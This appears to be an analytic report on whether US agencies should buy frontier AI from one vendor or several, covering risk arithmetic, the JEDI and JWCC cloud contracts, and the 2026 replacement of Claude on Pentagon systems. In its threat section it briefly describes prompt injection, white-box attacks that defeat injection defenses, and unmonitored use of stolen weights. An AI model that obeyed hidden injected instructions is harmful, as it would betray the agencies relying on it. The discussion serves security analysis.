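# One AI Vendor or Several: The Security Trade-off in Government Procurement

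## How the number of vendors changes the risk

AI procurement is how a government chooses, pays for and approves the AI systems its staff use. It increasingly involves frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a handful of developers train them, and the main American ones are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. An agency can take its models from one developer or from several. Using one is simpler because the agency has one contract, one round of security checks and one company to call when something breaks. Using several gives the agency alternatives if a developer has an outage, has its model stolen, changes its terms or gets into a dispute with the government. But each additional developer is another company with something worth stealing, and its product is another that someone has to connect, test and approve.

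The State Department and NASA were in different positions when President Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27, 2026 to stop using Anthropic's AI, after what PBS described as a clash with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Thousands of State Department staff used an internal chatbot, StateChat, for summarizing, drafting and translation. It ran on Palantir software and could draw on more than one model. According to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, a source with direct knowledge of the system thought the order validated that design. NASA was piloting a chatbot on Anthropic's model, Claude, at one research center and planning a second chatbot at another, and it was unclear whether either had a substitute ready.

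By mid-March StateChat was running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The switch moved the chatbot's training data cutoff back 13 months, from June 2025 to May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). Staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had until March 6 to move them. The service continued, however, and in July the department published a playbook for other agencies based on the chatbot, as Smith (2026) reported in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*. By October the department had trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*.

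The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because NASA's chatbots were still at the pilot and planning stages, so NASA had less to lose. The Treasury, where about 100 engineers used Anthropic's products for coding, told FedScoop that they had moved easily to OpenAI's and Google's tools. A coding assistant is fairly self-contained, which makes it easier to replace. The value of a second vendor seems to depend a good deal on what an agency has built around the first.

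### What a government buys

To use a frontier model, an agency needs the model itself, a host, an integration and an approval, and it often gets them from different organizations. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to improve its performance. The host is the data center and cloud service that runs the model. The integration is the software that connects the model to the agency's documents, logins and daily work. For example, FedScoop found that the Department of Veterans Affairs' cybersecurity center used a tool from Andesite AI that ran on Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models.

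All of these companies are vendors because they receive government money, but they are not interchangeable. If the department had bought a second security tool from a different company, and that tool also called Claude through Bedrock, the department would have added a vendor but still depended on Anthropic and Amazon just as much.

Much of the work goes into a less visible step, accreditation, which is the formal permission a product needs before it may handle government data of a given sensitivity. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which supports the military's networks, sets out a scale of Impact Levels for the Pentagon's cloud systems. Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, and Level 5 is for the part of it that needs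 additional protection, including unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. Other rules govern information classified above Secret.

A host first obtains a provisional authorization, which confirms that it meets the standard for a given level. The official in charge of each system built on that host must still obtain a separate authority to operate, register the system's network connections and arrange for someone to defend it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises its authorization as reusable because it shortens the approval of every system on its cloud.

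So a second model should cost much less to approve on a host that the government has already cleared than on a new one. Developers have taken the same shortcut. Anthropic reached federal agencies through Palantir, Amazon and Google Cloud while it was still working toward its own certification under FedRAMP, the government-wide security program for cloud services. But according to DISA's guide, a system inherits its host's remaining risk along with its security controls, so two models on one host share that risk. The cheapest way to add a vendor therefore adds less independence than the vendor count suggests.

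### Contracts, approvals, deployments and use

People use "multi-vendor" for at least four different situations, and a government can be multi-vendor in one of them and not in the next.

A signed contract is the weakest evidence that the government uses several vendors. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) put xAI's award at up to $200 million, but Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the full sums depended on options that the Pentagon had yet to exercise. On the civilian side, Anthropic was one of several companies that offered agencies their AI for $1 a year, so little money was at stake whether an agency accepted the offer or ignored it. FedScoop could not establish how many agencies had accepted.

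The next stage is accreditation, when security officials have cleared a product for a certain kind of data. TechRadar reported that the US Senate had approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for its staff by March 2026. These three products do not necessarily rely on three independent developers, because Microsoft originally built Copilot on OpenAI's models.

A product is deployed once it is connected to real systems and staff can open it. The Office of Personnel Management had listed Claude in its inventory of AI uses, but only in a sandbox (a walled-off trial environment), and said that losing the model should not affect its work. The last stage is use, meaning the share of the government's AI work that runs on each model. An agency that never opens its subscription adds nothing to that share, unlike the Treasury's 100 engineers, who were users.

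A government has to negotiate with an extra vendor, review its security and integrate its product before getting any use from it. Until the vendor's model is connected, it cannot quickly take over the work if the government loses another vendor. A government that stops at the contract gains some bargaining power and perhaps a faster start, but very little resilience.

It is hard to find out which AI vendors an agency depends on. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it called almost certainly an undercount. The inventories leave out the Defense Department, national security uses and most research. Some entries name only the cloud provider or the integrator (the company that builds other companies' models into a government system). The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude. When the order came, the health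 department told its information officers to start by identifying which of their systems depended on Anthropic and what the alternatives were, which suggests that they did not already have a complete list.

### What can go wrong

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. Attacks on availability stop people from using the system, attacks on integrity make it produce what the attacker wants, and attacks on privacy extract restricted information. NIST adds a category for misuse, in which someone gets around the limits the owner has placed on a model. The privacy category includes both the theft of a model's weights and the leak of sensitive material that the model reads. These are very different losses for a government customer, so when comparing one vendor with several, it is better to count four harms: stolen weights, leaked government data,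 lost service, and manipulated or wrong output.

Leaked data means that prompts, documents or logs escape from a vendor's systems. Service can be lost without an attack. StateChat, for example, lost Claude because the government itself ordered the removal. An attacker can manipulate a model's output by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Output can also be wrong because the model made a mistake.

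When a model's weights are stolen, the most obvious loss is to the developer, which paid for the training and loses its secret. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to run a model. A thief pays only the running cost. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then run the model with no restrictions and no monitoring. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind a model, which would help a rival build the next one.

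An outsider attacking a hosted model normally has to send queries through the developer's service, where the developer can log them, limit them and close the account. Someone with a copy of the model the government runs can practice in private for as long as they like, examine the model's internal workings, and approach the government's system only once an attack works. NIST warns that attackers who know a model's weights and architecture can mount more powerful attacks, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), with full access to the models' weights, beat two published defenses against prompt injection in up to 70% of attempts.

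Access to a model's weights helps an attacker but does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), attacks that only sent queries did considerably better than attacks that used the weights. But a thief who has the weights can use either kind of attack without anyone watching.

No one can take back stolen model weights. The developer can retrain or replace the model, and a customer that has access to another model can move its sensitive work there. Moving work to a second model when the first becomes unavailable or untrusted is called failover, and it is the main benefit a second vendor is supposed to provide.

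### The arithmetic of adding vendors

Suppose a government has four vendors, each with an illustrative 10% chance of a serious compromise per year. Suppose also that these chances are independent, meaning a breach at one vendor doesn't change the chance of a breach at another. The chance that all four avoid a compromise that year is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 34%. The chance that all four are compromised is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. For n vendors, each with a yearly chance p, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that all are compromised is pⁿ.

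If each vendor has a 10% chance of being compromised, the expected share of the government's AI work affected is 10% with either one vendor or four. With four vendors and use spread evenly among them, each carries 25% of the work and adds 2.5 percentage points (10% of 25%) to the total.

| Vendors | At least one compromise | All compromised | Expected share of use affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
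| 2 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% | 10% |

The average in the last column is the same for any number of vendors, but the trouble is spread differently across the years. A government with one vendor has no trouble in nine years out of ten, and in the other year all of its work is affected. A government with four vendors has trouble far more often, but on a smaller scale. A quarter of its work is affected in about 29 years out of 100, half in about five, and more than half very rarely.

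The relevant column depends on the harm. If every vendor handles the same secret documents, a breach at any one of them exposes the secrets, so the figure to use is 34%. If the concern is lost service and failover works, the government is without AI only when all four vendors are down, so the figure is 0.01%. Manipulated output mostly damages the work that runs on the manipulated model, so the expected share of 10% is the better guide. However, a model that can act on a network might let an intruder into unrelated systems, in which case the 34% figure may apply. Two columns apply to stolen weights. An adversary gains a capable model from any one theft, so 34% is the relevant figure for that harm, but the attacks it rehearses on the model threaten only systems that run the same model or a very similar one, so the expected share matters too.

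The table leaves out time, which affects outages and thefts differently. Outages are temporary, so four vendors could each have one in the same year without ever being down together, and 0.01% is probably too high for short interruptions. The theft of secrets or weights can't be undone, so the risk builds up over the years. At the same illustrative 10% a year, the chance of at least one theft over five years is 41% with one vendor and 88% with four.

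It also assumes that every vendor is equally secure, and the results depend heavily on this. Suppose a government's only vendor has a 5% yearly chance of compromise, and the government moves half the work to a second vendor with a 20% chance. The chance of losing every vendor falls from 5% to 1%, but the chance of at least one compromise rises from 5% to 24%, and the expected share of work affected rises from 5% to 12.5%. Adding a careless vendor can therefore reduce the risk of outages while increasing nearly every other risk.

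### When one event hits every vendor

The 0.01% is the most fragile number in the table because it holds only if the vendors' risks are independent. The idea that variety protects comes from an older debate about software monoculture, in which security researchers argued that if nearly every computer runs the same operating system, one flaw can affect almost all of them. Using several vendors therefore reduces the risk only to the extent that they differ from one another.

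A single event or flaw can disable or compromise several vendors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For AI vendors, the cause might be a fault at a cloud company that hosts all of them, a break-in at the integrator whose platform connects them, or an attack that works on every model. StateChat offered several models, but staff reached them through one platform, so a failure of that platform would presumably have cut off access to all of them.

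If the example also includes a 2% yearly chance of an event that hits all four vendors, the chance of losing all of them becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 2%. That is roughly 200 times the earlier figure, and almost none of it depends on how well the individual companies protect themselves. Even a 0.01% yearly chance of such an event would double the earlier risk of losing all four.

The common cause also changes how much each further vendor helps. If the 2% event would hit every vendor, however many there are, the chance of losing all of them is 11.8% with one vendor, 3.0% with two, 2.1% with three and 2.0% with four. The second vendor lowers the chance by almost nine percentage points, the third by a bit less than one, and the fourth by less than a tenth of one. By then, halving the chance of the common cause, for instance by putting one of the government's models on a separate host,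 would reduce the risk far more than signing a fifth developer. Different starting figures would change the point at which this happens, but adding similar vendors can't reduce the risk below the chance of the common cause.

### Counting vendors by use

The analysis so far assumes that the four vendors share the work equally, but real users have no particular reason to divide it that way. Suppose that one model carries 85% of the work and the other three carry 5% each. The government still has four contracts, four accreditations and four deployed products, but it has less protection than if the vendors shared the work equally. There is a standard way to measure how much protection it has.

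Competition authorities measure how lopsided a market is by squaring each company's share and adding up the results, as the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains. One divided by that sum gives the effective number of vendors. With four equal shares, the sum is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and the effective number is 4. With shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5%, the sum is 0.7225 + 3 × 0.0025, or 0.73, and the effective number is about 1.4.

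The department works with whole percentages, so 0.73 becomes 7,300 on its scale. It generally treats anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated, but that threshold is not much use here because it is meant for judging mergers, and even an equal split among four vendors scores 2,500. The effective number is more useful. If the vendors fail independently and with the same probability p, the variance of the share of work affected in a year (the usual measure of how far results swing around their average) is exactly p(1 − p) divided by the effective number. A government with shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5% therefore faces the same variance as one with 1.4 equal vendors.

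If the government divides its work evenly among the vendors, the chance that a compromise affects three-quarters or more of that work is about 0.4% a year. The chance rises to at least 10% if one vendor handles 85% of the work, because a compromise of that vendor alone is enough. The expected share of work affected is 10% in both cases, but the uneven split removes most of the protection against a very bad year, which was the reason for having several vendors.

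Failover is also harder. If the dominant model disappears, the other three have to go from 15% of the work to all of it, nearly seven times their previous load, in tools that staff may have built around the missing model. But even a small share of use helps more than the effective number implies. A product that carries 5% of the work already has its accreditation, its connections and some people who know how to use it, so it can expand more readily than one that exists only as a contract and has to start with the paperwork.

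### Three objections to test

Anyone who argues for several vendors has to answer three objections. Each depends on facts about particular companies and agencies, so the arithmetic can't settle them.

The added risk of theft depends on how much a government contract increases a developer's exposure, either by drawing attackers to it or by placing new copies of its weights and new stores of government data where somebody can reach them. If each added developer is another target, the rise from 10% to 34% describes a real increase in danger. But large developers hold valuable weights that spies may want whether or not a given government buys from them.

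Adding vendors also adds work. Every product needs its own integration and approval, often by the same people who would otherwise be securing the first product. Using a shared host or integrator reduces this work, but it also makes it more likely that one fault will disable every product that depends on it.

The last is that staff with a free choice will tend to pick whatever works best, and if one model is clearly ahead, they may all pick it. A government could then pay for four vendors and accept four vendors' exposure to theft, but end up with an effective number close to one. Officials could push work toward weaker models to keep the shares even, but they would give up capability every day to protect against a loss that might never happen.

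## From one cloud contract to four AI awards, 2018 to 2025

The objection that every added vendor means more work and more places to make a mistake is older than frontier AI. The Pentagon argued this at length in 2018, when it was defending a plan to buy most of its cloud computing from one company. In 2025 it gave contracts to four AI developers and said almost nothing about why it wanted four.

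The 2018 plan was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over up to ten years. The military already had more than 500 cloud projects, which its branches bought, managed and secured separately, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020). Officials wanted JEDI to host 80% of the department's applications, with 10% in data centers and the remaining 10% at at least one other cloud company for special needs. If the data centers count as one vendor and the other cloud company as another, the effective number of vendors is about 1.5.

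Part of the security case for JEDI was an argument against having 500 uncoordinated projects, and almost any consolidation looks safer than that. It was harder to determine whether one well-run cloud would be safer than two or three.

### Why officials wanted one cloud

JEDI was an ordering contract, in which the government agrees the terms once and then places "task orders" as needs arise. Federal rules for these contracts favor several winners, so an official who wants only one has to justify it in writing. The contracting officer signed her justification in July 2018, giving three grounds: a single winner would offer better terms, several contracts would cost more to administer than they were worth, and several winners would not be in the government's interest. She made the security argument under the third ground.

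Her reasoning is recorded in *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), a ruling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts. She wrote that security inside one cloud is largely standard and automatic. Critics feared that one attack could reach everything in a single cloud, so she compared it to a honeycomb, with each user's data and applications walled off from the rest. But staff have to manually configure the connections between clouds, which she called "seams," and a mistake at either end gives an attacker a new way in.

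This argument is strongest when data has to move between clouds, as the Pentagon intended. If two clouds hold unrelated work and never exchange data, there is no connection between them to secure, although someone still has to learn how to secure each cloud.

The other argument for a single vendor was about learning. The deputy director of the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon technology team that did much of the planning, told GAO that bringing in even one vendor would occupy a considerable share of the department's technical experts. He said of bringing in several at once, "I just don't think we have the technical expertise to do that well."

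The Pentagon planned to follow the CIA's example by starting with one cloud vendor and adding others later. A Defense Digital Service official told the inspector general that the CIA hired a single cloud company in 2013 because its staff did not yet understand cloud security well enough to connect and protect several clouds. In March 2019 the CIA announced that its next cloud contract would have several vendors. The Pentagon's own strategy of December 2018 also called for a combination of clouds and providers in the long run.

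In a May 2018 report to Congress quoted by Federal News Network, officials also argued that choosing several winners would delay new capabilities for troops, because the department would have to hold a new competition for every task order.

The cost argument for a single award was the most precise and has held up the worst. The contracting officer put the administrative cost of a task order at $127,851.84 with several vendors and $2,595.71 with one. She concluded that at 4,032 orders a year, a single award could save more than $500 million over the contract's ten years. These figures, as DoD OIG reports them, are inconsistent, because that many orders would save about $505 million a year, or $5 billion over the contract. Either 4,032 was the total for the decade or her estimate of the saving was ten times too low. When investigators asked for documents supporting her calculations and analysis,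 she provided none and said the estimates came from her team's professional experience. By contrast, GAO found significant documentation of the security concerns in the department's files.

The department's formal comparison of its options had a different weakness. Its cloud office started by assuming that several vendors would increase complexity and cost, according to Bruggink (2019), the trial judge who later heard the dispute, in *Oracle America, Inc. v. The United States*. That assumption made the office likely to reach the same conclusion. The office scored five arrangements against eight objectives. The single-vendor cloud met seven, while the same cloud split among several vendors met three by the inspector general's count, or four by Bruggink's.

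The department was leaning toward one vendor before it heard from the industry. Its planning summary of November 6, 2017 described a single award, and companies' responses to its request for information arrived on November 17. A former Amazon employee was among the officials who had argued for one vendor that October, and he returned to Amazon the following month. The contracting officer concluded that he had not affected the outcome, and Bruggink found her conclusion rational.

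### What the other side said

Microsoft told the Pentagon that several vendors would give it more flexibility and avoid "a single point of failure." Google, IBM and Oracle also argued against relying on one company. AWS said that one vendor would make systems more consistent and easier to maintain, though it conceded that several awards might produce fewer legal challenges. All of these companies wanted the Pentagon's business, so their advice is weak evidence.

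Officials did try to avoid a single point of failure. They required the winner to have at least three data centers, 150 miles or more apart, that could automatically take over from one another. This protects against a fire or a power cut at one site, but not against the company itself being compromised, falling out with the government or pushing a faulty update to every site. A second vendor would help in those cases.

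Notes from a 2017 planning meeting show that the defense secretary and his deputy also feared vendor lock-in. The contract therefore required the winner to supply and test a plan for moving the department's work elsewhere. Supporters of the single award cited such terms as evidence that the Pentagon could leave, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense's JEDI Cloud Program*. A tested exit plan protects against lock-in, but carrying it out is much slower than failing over to a second vendor that staff already use.

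### Oracle's challenge

Oracle challenged the single award three times and lost each time. GAO rejected its protest in November 2018, noting that an agency has wide discretion to decide what it needs. In July 2019 Bruggink upheld the contracting officer's reasoning but found that the under secretary, a more senior official, had made a legal error. The law barred single awards above $112 million unless one of four exceptions applied, and the under secretary had chosen the exception for contracts with prices fixed in advance. JEDI did not qualify because it would let the winner add services that did not exist yet, and their prices could not be fixed in advance.

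The error did not help Oracle because, when it bid, it lacked the FedRAMP authorization that the Pentagon required for the three data centers. Bruggink reasoned that Oracle would also have failed in a competition with several winners, because the security concerns then "would ratchet up, not down." In September 2020 the appeals court left that conclusion in place in *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States* (Bryson, 2020).

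These rulings are limited evidence that several clouds are harder to secure than one. Bruggink asked whether officials had a rational basis for their decision, and he relied on the department's own documents for the security claim. None of the three rulings tested that claim by comparing breach rates for one cloud and several.

By then the single award had also led to a lawsuit. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019, and Amazon sued in December, alleging serious errors in the evaluation and improper pressure from President Trump. In February 2020 a judge halted work on the contract after finding that Amazon was likely to prove the Pentagon had wrongly assessed one part of Microsoft's bid. When there is only one winner, the losers have a strong reason to sue, and one injunction can stop all the work. Officials had wanted one vendor partly because it would be faster, but the Pentagon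 cancelled JEDI in July 2021, nearly four years after the memo that started the project.

### Four clouds, unevenly visible

In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion (Degges, 2022, *AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle Land $9B Multi-Award DOD Contract*). Oracle had failed JEDI's minimum security test four years earlier. It told the appeals court in 2020 that it now met the standard, so at least some of the gap between vendors had been a matter of time and paperwork.

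In 2018, Pentagon officials defended the choice of a single cloud vendor by telling Congress that the market did not yet offer secure, workable connections between different companies' products, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon justifies single-award approach to JEDI cloud*. Those connections still take money and effort. When the Navy ordered cloud services from Google and Oracle in December 2025, the order included tools for making different clouds work together, ExecutiveBiz reported. The order shows that the military can pay for help managing these connections, but not that it manages them well.

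The fear that every order would need its own competition was overstated. DISA, which runs JWCC, placed orders with Amazon for $76 million and Microsoft for $65 million without competition, and both survived protests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2's Protests* (2026). There were also far fewer orders than the JEDI forecast predicted. Sweetspot's *JWCC*, a page on a contract-data site, lists 190. Even at the 2018 estimate of about $128,000 each, those would cost roughly $24 million to administer. This is only a rough check, because JWCC orders may be larger than the ones officials expected under JEDI, but it makes a saving of $500 million hard to believe.

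It is harder to say whether the work has spread across the four companies. Each received a first order of up to $3.8 million, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program*. Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars* noted that about 15 months after the award, the total had passed $600 million and it was unclear which company had received the most. By 2025 the total was $2.7 billion. The Pentagon official who announced it broke it down by how secret the work was but not by vendor, MeriTalk (2025) reported.

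All four vendors seem to have received real work under JWCC, beyond the contract itself. The Department of the Navy has placed orders with each of them, and Google and Oracle, which had less of the commercial market, won their December 2025 orders in competition. But OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) describes a single order more than a hundred times the size of each company's first one. The few visible orders are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to calculate JWCC's effective number of vendors.

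### What the Pentagon bought in July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after a similar award to OpenAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million and was for developing prototypes of "agentic workflows," in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering questions. Breaking Defense gave the example of an agent that can book vacation hotels with your credit card, when a chatbot can only suggest an itinerary.

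A contract's ceiling is the most the government may spend under it, which can be far more than the government has promised to spend. JEDI had a ceiling of $10 billion but a guaranteed minimum of $1 million. JWCC guaranteed each company $100,000. For the 2025 awards, the CDAO announced a ceiling but no minimum. Even if the Pentagon used every option, the total of $800 million would have been less than a tenth of one percent of its yearly budget. OpenAI alone was reporting $10 billion in annualized revenue at the time, so the awards probably gave the Pentagon little financial leverage over the larger developers.

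The officials' stated reasons concerned adoption. According to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, they wanted to draw on the companies' technology and talent, give the department more experience with frontier models, and help the companies understand national security needs. Doug Matty, who led the CDAO, said that using commercially available products would speed up the use of advanced AI in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. The CDAO did not say that four vendors would be more secure than one or that a second could take over if the first became unavailable, and it did not explain why it chose four.

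The public record from July 2025 doesn't support the idea that the Pentagon chose four vendors to guard against losing one. Officials may still have had resilience in mind. They had worried about lock-in since at least 2017, and a press release is a poor guide to all their reasons. Resilience became a much more attractive explanation in February 2026, when the government ordered agencies to stop using one of the four.

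Contracting law partly explains the contrast with 2018. Officials who wanted a single cloud company had to justify that choice in writing, and Oracle then challenged it in court. Contracting rules usually favor several winners, so officials who choose four face no similar burden. As a result, the Pentagon left a detailed public argument for using one vendor and hardly any for using several, but this difference is weak evidence of which choice was right.

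The old worry about seams between vendors' systems applies only partly to AI. An agency can keep its documents in one place and send questions to several models without scattering its data across four companies' systems. Agents make this harder because a model that books travel or moves supplies needs permission to act inside other systems. Each additional developer's agent needs its own permissions, which someone can set wrongly.

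Alongside the awards, the CDAO was offering models through shared platforms, another way to limit the number of connections. These included an Army workspace run on software from Ask Sage, and Maven Smart System, a military data platform that Palantir builds. GovConWire's *CDAO Partners With Frontier AI Companies to Strengthen National Security Capabilities* adds that the Pentagon was working with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to use the whole government's buying power. A shared platform lets staff use several models through one set of logins and controls. This is close to the 2018 ideal of a single, well-understood environment, but it creates the same shared point of failure as StateChat's platform.

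### The objections to secrecy and to xAI

Criticism in the first days concerned what the Pentagon had left out and whom it had included. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, pointed out that the department did not specify which missions the agents would serve. It had previously mentioned intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection, but these are very broad. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the four companies were building substitutes or unrelated products. The difference matters a great deal for resilience, because a logistics agent from one developer cannot back up an intelligence agent from another.

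xAI was the most contentious choice. Shortly before the award, its chatbot, Grok, had produced a series of racist and antisemitic comments after an update and had called itself "MechaHitler." Albon also drew attention to the position of Elon Musk, the company's owner. He had spent months pushing from inside the White House to cut federal spending, and his own federal business was now set to grow. Trump, who had since fallen out with him publicly, had threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts.

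The CDAO's announcement described all four companies as leaders in frontier AI. It addressed neither complaint and did not mention Grok's behavior or how officials had compared the candidates. Matty's statement was about the benefits of commercial AI in general.

Grok's outburst is weak evidence about whether xAI could protect its model weights or government data, which depends on different people and controls. It is more relevant to the risk of wrong or manipulated output, because an update had badly changed the model's behavior and xAI had released it anyway. The dispute between Trump and Musk bears on a third risk, lost service, because a vendor whose owner is fighting with the president may be a poor backup for one that the president has just banned.

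### Four contracts and one classified model

The awards did not settle when, or whether, each company's model would reach classified networks. The contracting officer foresaw a similar problem for the cloud in 2018. She wrote that a vendor has to spend heavily on equipment and accreditation before it can handle secret work, and that a single winner could expect to earn that money back. With several winners, she expected each company to charge more because each would win fewer orders. An award with a $200 million ceiling and no announced minimum gave an AI developer little assurance that it would recover the same kind of investment.

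At the start of 2026, all four developers had contracts, but Claude was the only one of their models in use on the Pentagon's classified networks, so there was still effectively one vendor for classified work.

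## Replacing Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, 2026

The Pentagon seems to have come to depend on Claude without deciding to. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the security checks for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and for more than a year Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary and chief technology officer at the Pentagon, later attributed this partly to salesmanship, saying that other AI companies had pursued large customers less aggressively and had not placed engineers with them in the same way (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

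Palantir, which had partnered with Anthropic to host Claude inside secure military networks, also built Claude into Maven Smart System. Maven ran on Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so its users depended on three companies. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI center, told the newspaper that Maven combines intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops.

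Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It summarized information and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. But McNamee, summarizing the Washington Post's reporting for Capital Brief, wrote that Claude was embedded in Maven, which was identifying and ranking targets during the American campaign in Iran.

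### The dispute over terms

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person's authorization. The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough to be safe in such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses," with no limits beyond the law. Michael called it undemocratic for a company to impose stricter limits than the law, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO 'pretty confident' about life after Anthropic*.

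The Pentagon's position can reasonably be defended even if it never planned to do either of the forbidden things. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, wrote that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. A commander can't always tell in advance whether the vendor will treat a borderline task as forbidden. But Anthropic was not the only one worried about relying solely on the law. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March over surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization, which she said had needed more deliberation.

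The disagreement became a crisis after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, in early January 2026. Shanahan said an image had circulated showing Claude running alongside Maven during the raid. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic has called the inquiry routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access.

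Michael said he imagined a guardrail or a refusal disabling the software in the middle of the next such raid. He took this concern to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and called it "a whoa moment for the whole leadership." He also worried that a rogue developer could sabotage a model, for example by training it to hallucinate. These fears were hypothetical, and Anthropic's question had not interrupted anything. The dependence was real, however, and the department's leaders seem not to have noticed it for more than a year.

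Relations worsened over the following weeks. In Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, a defense official said the military was starting to see Anthropic's models as a possible "supply chain risk" and made vague threats about barring subcontractors from using them. On February 27, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said the same day that he was designating the company a supply chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). He also announced on X that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The company replied that he had no authority to impose that.

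Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. The deal came so quickly that negotiations had almost certainly begun earlier.

### How long the switch took

In mid-March Michael told a defense conference that he was "pretty confident" the military could replace Claude before the six months were up. The Pentagon had deployed OpenAI's model in the previous few weeks, and Google's Gemini would be next. He said workflows were very similar across models, so he expected minimal disruption. It was unclear from his remarks how much of this deployment was already on classified networks, because he also spoke of the models moving up to "different classification networks" in the future.

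People closer to the software described a harder job. Maven relied on multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude, two people familiar with it told Reuters. The Reuters article, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), called removing Claude "painful." A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple. But engineers had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and its replacement needed new security reviews and approvals before handling classified data. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

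By May, Michael was making much the same point, saying that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on" and that he couldn't easily have turned on a few other models, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*. This is compatible with what he said in March if the models were interchangeable and the delay came from everything around them. But it suggests that the interchangeability of models is a poor guide to how quickly an organization can switch between them.

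In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) also quoted him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest was on track to move by the end of the month.

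| Time since the February 27 order | State of the replacement |
|---|---|
| Hours | OpenAI announces a deal for classified networks |
| About 2½ weeks | Michael says OpenAI's model is deployed and Gemini is next |
| 14 weeks | Tests of three developers' models continue on classified systems |
| 26 weeks | Trump's six-month deadline passes |
| 28 weeks | About 90% of the work has moved, including Maven |
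| 31 weeks | Michael's target for finishing |

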